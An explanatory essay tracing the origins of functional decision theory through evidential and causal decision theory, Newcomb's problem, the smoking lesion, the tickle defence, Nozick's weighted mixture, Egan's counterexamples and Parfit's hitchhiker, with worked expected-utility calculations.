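# The Origins of Functional Decision Theory: The Cases and Theories That Led to It

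## What is functional decision theory, and which theories did it set out to replace?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published it under that name in *Functional Decision Theory*. They proposed that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best outcome. If someone else runs the same function, or accurately predicts its output, the agent should consider how that output affects what they do, as well as the effects of her own action.

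Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to replace the two standard philosophical theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). All three lead to the same act in most everyday choices, so those choices give no reason to prefer one. The theories can lead to different acts in *Newcomblike problems*, in which the agent's act is correlated with something valuable that the act does not cause. In the original, Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would leave behind a visible thousand dollars. Followers of CDT end up richer in some Newcomblike problems and followers of EDT in others, so a person who switched between the theories at the right times could do better than followers of either. Yudkowsky and Soares took this as evidence against both theories as accounts of rationality.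 Their argument judges a theory by what its followers get on average, a standard that defenders of CDT dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these defenders usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people.

### Expected utility

All three theories start from expected utility. *Utility* is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome, all things considered. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass and to have fun, and she thinks studying would greatly improve her chances of passing.

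| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| She does not study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study, but the margin is small. If studying raised her chance of passing only to 80%, its expected utility would fall to −0.8, and she would do better not to study.

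In general, for an act A and the possible states of the world S₁ to Sₙ (here, passing and failing):

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ if A) × u(A and Sₙ)

P stands for the agent's probabilities and u for her utilities. Nearly everything that divides EDT, CDT and FDT lies in the word "if".

### Dominance

The student might be tempted to skip the arithmetic and reason that she is better off not studying, whatever is going to happen. If she is going to pass, not studying is better, since 5 is more than 1. If she is going to fail, not studying is still better, since −2 is more than −8. This reasoning appeals to the principle of *dominance*, by which an agent should prefer one act to another if it is better in some states of the world and worse in none. The principle is attractive because it needs no probabilities.

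Dominance gives the student bad advice here, because studying changes how likely she is to pass. Dominance is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two kinds of independence. A state is *causally* independent of an act if the act has no influence on it. It is *probabilistically* independent if learning of the act would not change the agent's confidence that the state holds. Neither kind of independence holds in the student's case, so nobody disagrees about what she should do.

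With a small change to the story, studying can be causally independent of passing without being probabilistically independent of it. Suppose the student sat the exam yesterday and is wondering whether to go over the material again tonight. Nothing she does now can affect the mark. But students who study even after an exam are mostly diligent, and diligent students mostly pass, so studying tonight would still be evidence that she passed. A theorist who requires only causal independence will let her reason by dominance and put the books away, but one who requires probabilistic independence won't let her use dominance reasoning here.

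### Conditional probabilities and counterfactuals

In probability theory, "the probability of S if A" can be read as the *conditional probability* of S given A, written P(S | A), which is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that A holds. It is the share of cases with A true in which S is also true. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would happen if something were different, and its probability can differ from the conditional probability.

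Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between conditional and counterfactual reasoning with an agent who must choose between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Conditional on her picking up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she took the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply be poorer. In the first case, we reason conditionally, treating her act as evidence about the world and inferring circumstances that would explain it, such as the man's offer. When we reason counterfactually, as in the second case, we leave the world as it was up to the moment of choice, change only her act, and work out what follows.

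The same two ways of supposing something also apply outside decisions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example from the Second World War. We know that Hitler did not use nuclear weapons, so if Germany did have them in 1944, something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped him. But if Germany had had them in 1944, he would probably have used them.

The two bills show a difference in meaning but do not yet refute anyone. A follower of EDT takes account of what she has observed before she weighs her acts, so if she can see that the street is empty, she has much less reason to believe there is a buyer. However, if she is certain that she will take the $100, she gives taking the $1 probability zero. Probabilities conditional on taking the $1 are then undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero, though the counterfactual question of what she would have if she took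 the $1 still has an obvious answer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore state EDT so that the agent ignores acts with probability zero.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

EDT is the theory that one should take the act whose performance would be the best news, as judged by conditional probabilities. Richard Jeffrey gave the classical exposition in *The Logic of Decision*, which first appeared in 1965. In symbols, with O₁ to Oₙ for the possible outcomes, an agent should choose the act with the highest value of

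V(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ)

To evaluate an act under evidential decision theory, one multiplies the probability of each outcome, given that one performs the act, by how much one wants that outcome, then adds up the results. Part of the theory's appeal is that it relies on conditional probability, which has an exact definition, and does without causation. Philosophers have long disagreed about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy altogether.

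CDT is the theory that one should take the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. An early formula for it comes from a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to his colleague David Lewis in May 1972, and which appeared in print as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. Stalnaker put the probability of a counterfactual where the conditional probability had stood:

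U(A) = P(A > O₁) × u(O₁) + … + P(A > Oₙ) × u(Oₙ)

The expression A > O means "if I did A, O would follow". He argued that deliberating means comparing what will happen if I do one thing with what would happen if I did something else. An act can be evidence for a welcome state of affairs without helping to bring it about. "Only an ostrich" would count that evidence as a reason to perform the act, since the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

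Gibbard and Harper developed and published this proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They introduced the letters V, for how welcome the news of an act would be, and U, for how well the act serves the agent's goals. Other versions of CDT followed, partly because some counterfactuals, such as the claim that a coin would land heads if tossed, seem to be neither true nor false. Lewis (1981) avoided this difficulty by having the agent assign probabilities to complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her actions. All these versions agree on Newcomb's problem and the other standard cases.

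V and U rank the acts differently for the student who has already sat her exam. Keep the utilities from the table, and suppose that she is 90% confident of having passed given that she studies tonight and 20% confident given that she does not. Then V is the same as before, 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so by EDT she should study even though the exam is over. To find U, let p be her probability of having passed, which nothing she does tonight can change. Studying has expected utility 9p − 8, and not studying has 7p − 2. The difference is 6 − 2p in favour of not studying, which is at least 4 for any p, so by CDT she should not study. A follower of FDT would agree, because her mark depends on neither her act nor her decision function.

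Yudkowsky and Soares wrote evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) as versions of one formula, in which the agent weighs each outcome by its probability in the hypothetical situation where she takes a given action. They drew on the philosopher James Joyce, who proved in 1999 that EDT and CDT can share one account of how to value prospects and differ only over the standpoint from which an agent should assess her acts. Joyce left open which standpoint is right, and FDT is another answer to that question. Yudkowsky and Soares accept CDT's premise that counterfactuals should guide choice, but reject its account of which counterfactuals to use.

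### Causal graphs and interventions

The later theories in this history require a notation for what depends on what, and most use causal graphs, which come from the study of causation in statistics. A *causal graph* consists of *nodes*, which stand for things that can vary, and *arrows*, which run from causes to their direct effects. In the graph for the student with the finished exam, a node for her diligence has one arrow to her mark and another to whether she studies tonight. Her mark and whether she studies each have an arrow to a node for her utility, but no arrow connects them to each other.

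Her mark and her studying are still correlated, because they share a cause, her diligence. An onlooker who knows nothing about the student will be more confident that she passed if he sees her at her desk. If he already knows exactly how diligent she is, he learns nothing new about her mark from seeing her there. Diligence then *screens off* studying from the mark, meaning that once her diligence is known, neither is further evidence about the other. The same holds along a chain of causes. If studying helps a student pass only through what she learns, then for someone who knows how much she learned, the hours she studied are no further evidence about whether she passed. Greenland and Pearl explain in *Causal Diagrams* that one can read such independences directly off a graph.

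Evidential decision theorists can also use screening off to respond to the student case. The student presumably knows how diligent she is. If she takes that knowledge into account before she deliberates, studying tonight will not make her more confident that she passed, so EDT too allows her to put the books away. This reply works only to the extent that she actually knows the common cause, her diligence.

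An *intervention* sets a node to a chosen value from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A) for it, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Set the node to the chosen value and cut every arrow that leads into it.
2. Follow the arrows that lead out of it, and recalculate each node they reach.
3. Leave everything else as it was.

If the student intervenes on her own studying, she cuts the arrow from diligence to studying. Her probabilities for diligence and for the mark stay the same, and only the evening's fun changes. If she conditions on her studying instead, both probabilities change, because studying is evidence of diligence and diligence affects the mark. In this notation, CDT replaces P(O | A) in the evidential formula with P(O | do(A)). In the original story, where the exam is still to come, an arrow runs from studying to the mark. If the two don't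 also have a common cause, conditioning and intervening give the same probabilities, so EDT and CDT agree.

All of this assumes that the graph is already known. A causal decision theorist can use Pearl's account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. FDT also cuts arrows in the graph, but at the node for the output of the agent's decision function instead of the node for her physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no comparable account of how to find the arrows that lead out of that node.

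### Chronology

Much of the work between CDT and FDT took place outside academic journals, on mailing lists and on LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* gives most of the later dates below. LessWrong's index page *Timeless decision theory* dates one of Yudkowsky's early posts on his own theory to 20 July 2009. His full-length treatment is *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* came out in 1984, although Yudkowsky and Soares cite it under 1986.

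| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Robert Nozick publishes Newcomb's problem, in which dominance and expected utility seem to conflict. |
| 1978 | Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguish causal from evidential expected utility. |
| 1984 | Parfit publishes *Reasons and Persons*, the source of the hitchhiker problem, in which a stranded traveller needs a driver to believe his promise to pay. |
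| 2006 | Wei Dai sends a mailing list a first sketch of what becomes updateless decision theory (UDT). Gary Drescher publishes *Good and Real*. |
| 2009 | Vladimir Nesov poses counterfactual mugging, a case about paying up after losing a coin toss. Yudkowsky discusses timeless decision theory (TDT) on LessWrong, and Dai describes UDT there. |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky's paper on TDT appears. Dai revises UDT so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make. |
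| 2017 | Soares and Ben Levinstein release *Cheating Death in Damascus* in March. Yudkowsky and Soares release *Functional Decision Theory* in October. |

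## What did Newcomb's problem and the lesion problem show about the two older theories?

Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem into philosophy in a 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. The physicist William Newcomb had devised it, and Nozick heard it from a mutual friend in 1963. In the problem, a being that predicts people's choices extremely well sets out two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other, which is closed, contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). The being put the million in the closed box if it predicted she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would two-box or choose at random. It made its prediction before she chose, and she knows all of this.

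Nozick thought the agent should one-box if her choice could cause the earlier prediction, or if the being could see into the future. He excluded these easy cases by stipulating that the being examines her beforehand with complicated apparatus and then applies a theory of how people in her state choose. Her earlier state helps to explain both the prediction and her choice, but her choice plays no part in explaining the prediction.

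| | The closed box is full | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A two-boxer reasons by dominance: whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the closed box has no back, so that a friend behind it can see inside. Whatever the friend sees, she knows that the agent would get more by taking both. In a later version of the problem, the agent can also see inside the box. A one-boxer replies that people who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with $1 million.

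### The arithmetic

Nozick's original essay gave no figure for the being's accuracy. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, supposed that it is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. If we let dollars stand for utility, the evidential values are:

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

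So EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. Her choice cannot affect what is in the box, so p is her probability for "if I took one box, the million would be there" and also for "if I took both, the million would be there". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is how Stalnaker's use of counterfactuals brings expected utility back into line with dominance:

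U(one-box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever p is.

The theories disagree whenever the being is right more than 50.05% of the time. EDT then favours one-boxing, while CDT favours two-boxing even if the being is certain to be right. Some one-boxers find two-boxing in that case absurd, since the choice seems to be between a million dollars and a thousand. The philosopher Howard Sobel disagreed, arguing that an agent who one-boxes with a perfect predictor is certain to get a million but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both.

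According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells, most philosophers in 1969 were familiar with Jeffrey's decision theory, and Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between that theory and dominance. However, whether dominance applies depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent considers the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" instead of "full" and "empty". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, so neither act dominates the other.

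A follower of EDT can defend this second table, because its states are probabilistically independent of the act if the being is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. A follower of CDT will answer that the states are not causally independent of the act, because if the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. Rewriting the table therefore can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which kind of independence matters.

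Nozick wrote that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was, and that many thought the other half silly. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Nozick's question to one-boxers

Nozick recommended taking both boxes, and he supported this with other cases in which an act is evidence for something it cannot influence. In one, a man is choosing between an academic career, which he would prefer, and an athletic one. The genes that incline people towards academic life also make them prone to a terrible disease. Choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has those genes, but avoiding it would not protect him, so Nozick thought he should choose the career he prefers. Another case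 concerned a vaccine, and a third concerned two brothers who choose separately, each knowing that his choice is evidence about a gene they may share, and so about what the other will do.

Nozick concluded from these cases that when dominance and conditional expected utility conflict, an agent should follow dominance if the conditional probabilities do not reflect any influence of the act on the state. This was already the central idea of CDT, although Nozick later said that it had not occurred to him to develop it into a rival theory.

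He did not expect the rule to persuade one-boxers. But they would presumably agree that the man should ignore the evidence about his genes, and that the person in the vaccine case and the brothers should also follow dominance. So he asked them what difference makes dominance right in those cases and wrong in Newcomb's problem.

Two-boxers often use the question as a challenge, but Nozick did not think that one-boxers lost the argument if they could not answer it. He granted that two-boxing is at least less obviously right than following dominance in the other cases. A two-boxer who says that the cases are alike must therefore explain why the right choice seems clear in the others but not in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky later answered the question by asking which acts an agent has reason to commit to in advance.

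### Solomon's problem and the smoking lesion

Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that there is no relevant difference. In their best-known example, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic kings often do this and that their subjects often overthrow them. The subjects revolt because of these kings' sneaky and ignoble bearing, not because of the affairs. Solomon either has that bearing or lacks it, whether or not he sends for the woman.

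Solomon's best option depends on which of Gibbard and Harper's two kinds of expected utility he maximizes. Sending for the woman has a low V because it would be evidence that he is uncharismatic and likely to lose his throne. But it has a higher U than leaving her alone, because it gets him what he wants and doesn't affect his chance of keeping the throne. Gibbard and Harper argued that U should guide choice, so Solomon should send for her (they set aside the morality of doing so). They added that Newcomb's problem has the same structure, so the agent there should take both boxes.

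The best-known case of this kind is the *smoking lesion*, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to a 1980 book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

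They do not say how strongly smoking indicates the lesion, so suppose that 90% of smokers have it and 10% of non-smokers do. The probability of avoiding cancer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 for a smoker, and 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.892 for a non-smoker. The evidential values are:

V(smoke) = 1,000 + 0.108 × 1,000,000 = 109,000

V(refrain) = 0.892 × 1,000,000 = 892,000

Under EDT, she should not smoke. But she either already has the lesion or does not, and in both cases smoking would leave her $1,000 better off. This is the same causal gain as from taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

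| Case | What is already settled | The act that is bad news | What the act gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Whether the box is full | Taking both boxes | $1,000 |
| Nozick's career case | Whether he has the genes | Choosing academic life | The career he prefers |
| Solomon's problem | Whether he is charismatic | Sending for the woman | Her company |
| Smoking lesion | Whether she has the lesion | Smoking | The pleasure of smoking |

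Yudkowsky disliked the smoking example because smoking does cause cancer, and readers may let what they know about the real world affect their judgment. He replaced it with chewing gum and throat abscesses. People with a gene called CGTA tend to chew gum, and they also tend to die of abscesses:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

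Here chewing gum protects people with and without the gene, because it produces saliva that kills the bacteria. But most people who chew gum have the gene, so gum-chewers as a whole die more often than other people. (Yudkowsky puts their overall death rate at 90%, which is slightly too high to fit his table.) A follower of EDT who knew only these figures would refuse gum, even though it lowers her risk of death, because chewing it would be evidence that she has the gene. This is a more serious objection to EDT than the smoking lesion, where she gives up only a pleasure.

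### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can point to their winnings. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they average $990,000, while two-boxers average $11,000. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, phrases the evidential theorist's challenge to the causal theorist as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Gibbard and Harper replied that a good predictor who rewards irrational behaviour in advance will make irrational people rich. David Lewis gave a similar answer in a 1981 paper named after the challenge. He argued that two-boxers never had the chance to choose a million dollars, because the closed box was usually already empty when they chose. A two-boxer facing an empty closed box would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box, while a one-boxer with a full box could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. On this view, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor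 gave them better boxes, not because they made better use of what they had. Yudkowsky compares the causal theorists' view of the problem to a case in which a being pays people for believing that the sky is green. The payment might be a good reason to acquire the belief if one could, but it would not be evidence about the sky.

Two-boxers do face worse options when they choose, but the reply also calls one-boxing irrational, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that the reply begs the question as a stand-alone argument against a new theory. They accept it as a reasonable criticism of EDT, because EDT does badly in the smoking lesion, where nobody rewards or punishes anyone for a predicted choice. The causal theorist can argue that refusing to smoke is clearly irrational and that one-boxing is irrational by analogy. But this assumes the two cases are alike, so it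 is open to Nozick's question about what distinguishes them.

Success is also harder to measure than the challenge suggests. In the smoking lesion, people who refrain live longer on average than people who smoke, because fewer of them have the lesion. Counting who does well would therefore favour refraining, even though refraining saves nobody. The comparison avoids this mistake if it assumes that the lesion is equally common among followers of EDT and followers of CDT. The same share of each group will then die of cancer, but the followers of CDT will also have enjoyed smoking. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT still do better on this comparison, because the predictor responds to what they are going to choose. Greene concludes that their success in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because it does not generalise.

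### The tickle defence

In the smoking lesion problem, a follower of EDT might refrain from smoking because of a calculation about probabilities. It is not obvious that her refraining would then be evidence about her arteries, since the statistics came from people who smoked because they wanted to. Nozick noticed this difficulty with his own career case in 1969. He wrote in a note that *preferring* academic life should be as strong a sign of the bad genes as choosing it. A man who prefers academic life but becomes an athlete to avoid bad news has therefore probably gained no evidence that he lacks the genes.

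Eells developed this thought into a defence of EDT, which philosophers call the *tickle defence*. It assumes that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and that an agent can notice this desire in herself, like a tickle. Once she takes the desire into account, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her act. In causal-graph terms, the desire screens off the act from the lesion.

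Suppose she notices a strong craving and concludes that she has a 90% chance of having the lesion. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so the probability stays at 90% whether or not she smokes. The evidential values are now 109,000 for smoking and 108,000 for refraining, so under EDT she should smoke. The same reasoning would allow Solomon to send for the woman.

Eells's defence also changes EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. The being based its prediction on the agent's state before she chose. If it used only her beliefs and desires, and she knows them well enough, she can work out what it probably predicted. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about whether the box is full, so she expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the tickle defence gives a version of EDT that smokes and also two-boxes. It avoids the objection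 from the smoking lesion but gives up the winnings that had been the best argument for EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of *ratification*, a procedure that Jeffrey added to his theory in 1983. An agent using it supposes that she has made a final decision, and then asks whether she would still want to carry it out. If she had decided to one-box, the closed box would very probably be full, and changing her mind at the last moment would not empty it. Taking both boxes would then be worth $991,000 and taking one would be worth $990,000, so she would not want to carry out her decision. If she had decided to two-box, she would expect $11,000 from going through with it and only $10,000 from switching. Two-boxing is therefore the only decision she would still want to carry out.

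The tickle defence depends on the agent knowing herself well. If the lesion affects behaviour in a way she cannot detect, her smoking may still be evidence of it, in which case under EDT she should refrain. If the being in Newcomb's problem can detect something about her that she cannot, her choice may still be evidence about the box, in which case under EDT she should one-box. Her ignorance would thus affect both cases in the same way, but most people who want to one-box and smoke do not think either answer should depend on it.

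### Nozick's mixture

By the early 1990s Nozick no longer thought that either theory was wholly right. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, record that he returned to the problem in 1974 and in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). In the 1991 lectures that the book developed, he varied the amount in the first box. If it contained only $1, many two-boxers would become reluctant to risk the million for it. If it contained $900,000, many one-boxers would become reluctant to leave it behind. Yet two-boxing still dominates when the first box contains $1, and with a 99% accurate predictor V still favours one-boxing for any amount below $980,000. Nozick concluded that nobody is completely confident in the argument he or she follows.

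He proposed that an agent should give some weight to both kinds of expected utility and choose the act with the highest *decision-value*:

DV(A) = Wc × U(A) + We × V(A)

Wc is the weight she gives to CDT and We the weight she gives to EDT. Nozick thought that both theories capture legitimate reasons, so he meant the weights as more than a hedge against uncertainty about which theory is correct. He also suggested a third term for what an act symbolises.

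To illustrate why one theory might not suit every situation, Nozick imagined pills that turn people into consistent followers of CDT or EDT. In a world with many Newcomb's problems and large prizes, a follower of CDT should take the EDT pill, because taking it would cause future predictors to fill her boxes. In a world with many cases like the career and disease case, a follower of EDT without the tickle defence should take the CDT pill, because she can foresee that she would otherwise keep giving up real benefits.

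The formula explains why people might switch as the amount changes, but the weights it requires are peculiar. Suppose the first box contains X dollars and the weights add up to 1, with We the weight on EDT. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has the higher decision-value whenever X is less than 980,000 × We. An agent who gives the theories equal weight switches at $490,000. In the original problem, where X is 1,000, an agent will one-box if We is more than about a tenth of one percent. Someone who takes both boxes for $1,000 but not for $1 must therefore give EDT some weight, but less than about one part in a thousand. It is hard to believe that a typical two-boxer has so little confidence in EDT.

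The smoking lesion is a greater difficulty. With the figures used earlier, refraining has the higher V by $783,000 and smoking has the higher U by only $1,000, so an agent who gives the theories equal weight will refrain, which is the same mistake EDT makes. Nozick knew that his proposal gave weight to evidence of this kind, which he had thought absurd in 1969. He observed that such reasoning had been important in history, for example among Calvinists who saw certain conduct as a sign that God had chosen them for salvation, though not as a cause of his choice. That is good evidence that people reason this way, but not that they should. He also allowed that the weights might differ between kinds of decision, which would let an agent both one-box and smoke. But he had no theory of when they should differ, and such a theory would have to answer the question he had put to one-boxers in 1969.

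### Egan's counterexamples

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), the philosopher Andy Egan accepted that cases like the smoking lesion refute EDT, but argued that CDT fails in other cases. In one, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is confident that he is not a psychopath, and also that only a psychopath would press the button.

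Suppose he gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, and he values leaving the button alone at 0, a world without psychopaths at 1, and his own death at −50. Pressing the button cannot make him a psychopath, so CDT keeps the probability at 1%. The causal expected utility of pressing is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.49, which is greater than 0, so CDT recommends pressing. But if he presses the button, he will have strong evidence that he has just killed himself. Egan judged that pressing would be irrational, and EDT gives the same verdict because it uses the probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses.

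A causal theorist can answer that the man's probabilities should change while he deliberates. As he becomes inclined to press, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath, and under CDT he should then not press. If he then becomes confident that he won't press, he has less reason to fear that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks attractive again. CDT's advice depends on what he currently expects to do, so it is hard for him to follow.

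Causal theorists dismissed one-boxers' winnings as a reward for irrationality, but they cannot dismiss Egan's case this way because nobody in it is rewarding irrational people. The case doesn't help evidential theorists much either, since the smoking lesion problem still counts against their theory. Egan did not offer a replacement for the two theories. Yudkowsky reports that Egan ended by hoping some other formal theory would succeed where both had failed.

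## Why might it be rational to do what one would have committed to in advance?

Followers of CDT lose money in Newcomb's problem, and followers of EDT miss out on a pleasure in the smoking lesion problem. In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), followers of either theory do badly, and the person who turns them away doesn't care how they reason.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit imagined that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and that the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He cannot reward her on the spot, so he promises her a large reward once she has driven him home. But he knows that he never does what will be worse for himself, so he would break his promise once he was home. He cannot lie convincingly, so the stranger can tell, and she drives on without him. Parfit remarked that it would have been better for him to be trustworthy, meaning disposed to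 keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him.

Yudkowsky and Soares put figures on the story. In their version, the driver will take the traveller to the city if he will go to a cash machine there and give her $1,000. She cannot force him to pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. To see what the two older theories recommend, it helps to start at the end of the story and work back:

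1. In the city, a follower of CDT reasons that the ride is over and that nothing he does can affect it. Paying would only make him $1,000 poorer, so he refuses.
2. A follower of EDT has already observed that he is in the city. He is certain that the driver rescued him, whether or not he pays, so paying would only be news that he is $1,000 poorer. He refuses too.
3. In the desert, either traveller can work through these steps and foresee that he will refuse. He therefore cannot honestly say that he will pay.
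4. The driver probably detects the lie and leaves him there.

Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, the traveller already knows he is safe when he chooses, so his choice gives him no further evidence about the rescue.

Suppose the driver is as good at recognising honest promises as she is at detecting lies. A traveller who would pay has a 1% chance that she wrongly disbelieves him, and one who would refuse has a 1% chance that she wrongly believes him. Their expected losses are:

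Loss if he would pay = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

Loss if he would refuse = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

The payer is better off by $979,010 on average. He would still be ahead with any driver who was right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Causal theorists had said that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, but this is harder to say of the driver. In Yudkowsky's retelling, she is entirely selfish and will make the trip, which would cost her $20 in food and petrol, if she expects $100 in return. She would treat the traveller the same way whatever reasoning led him to pay.

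Yudkowsky also thought the case was realistic, because people can often guess something about what others will do. He gave the example of Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions. But Yudkowsky conceded that real hitchhikers would differ in other ways besides whether they pay. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. This last group would do best, at least until drivers learned to recognise them.

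The case must also exclude effects on the traveller's reputation, because it is a problem for the theories only if paying brings him no later benefit. If the driver might tell other people that he cheated her, CDT could recommend paying her so that he can get rides in the future.

### Gauthier on assurances

David Gauthier thought that someone in the traveller's position who refuses to pay has misjudged his reasons. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defended the *constrained maximiser*, a person who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others of the same disposition, even when she could gain by breaking them. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the most utility one can practically get from dealing with other people. Second, it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it.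 Most of the controversy is about the second step.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) illustrates the problem with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together, but the neighbour will help only if she expects help in return. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her would only make him worse off. They both know this, so she doesn't help him and each harvests alone.

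The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible. Gauthier argued that if he always picks the act with the best consequences from that moment on, his life will go worse than it could. He should instead compare whole courses of action, and choose the best one that it is possible to choose. The same comparison works for the hitchhiker. If the driver never makes mistakes, the traveller's options are:

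| Course of action | His loss | Can he choose it as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise sincerely, then refuse to pay | $0 | No |
| Promise sincerely, then pay | $1,000 | Yes |
| Make no sincere promise | $1,000,000 | Yes |

He might promise sincerely and later change his mind, but he cannot plan to do this, because a sincere promise includes the intention to pay and the belief that he will. The best course open to him therefore includes paying, and Gauthier held that this gives him a reason to pay when the time comes.

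Gauthier argued that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that a lack of talent does. A rational person chooses among the acts that are possible for her, and returning a neighbour's help is one of them. He was answering the possible objection that a rational farmer is already doing as well as he can, even if others might get help with the harvest because they are better liars or care more about their neighbours.

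He admitted that the farmer cannot sincerely promise to return the help if he believes that he is rational and that returning it would be irrational. The farmer's view of what will be rational in two weeks therefore affects what he can do today. This makes it useful for him to believe that he will have a good reason to help, but it does not yet show that he will have one.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

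Parfit argued this point against Gauthier for years. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he agreed that being trustworthy can be in a person's interests and that it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy, but he denied that it must then be rational to act on that disposition.

In one of his examples, two men who cannot deceive each other live on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The second man's only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the second man to acquire his disposition, but if he acts on it now and refuses to hand over the coconut, he will die.

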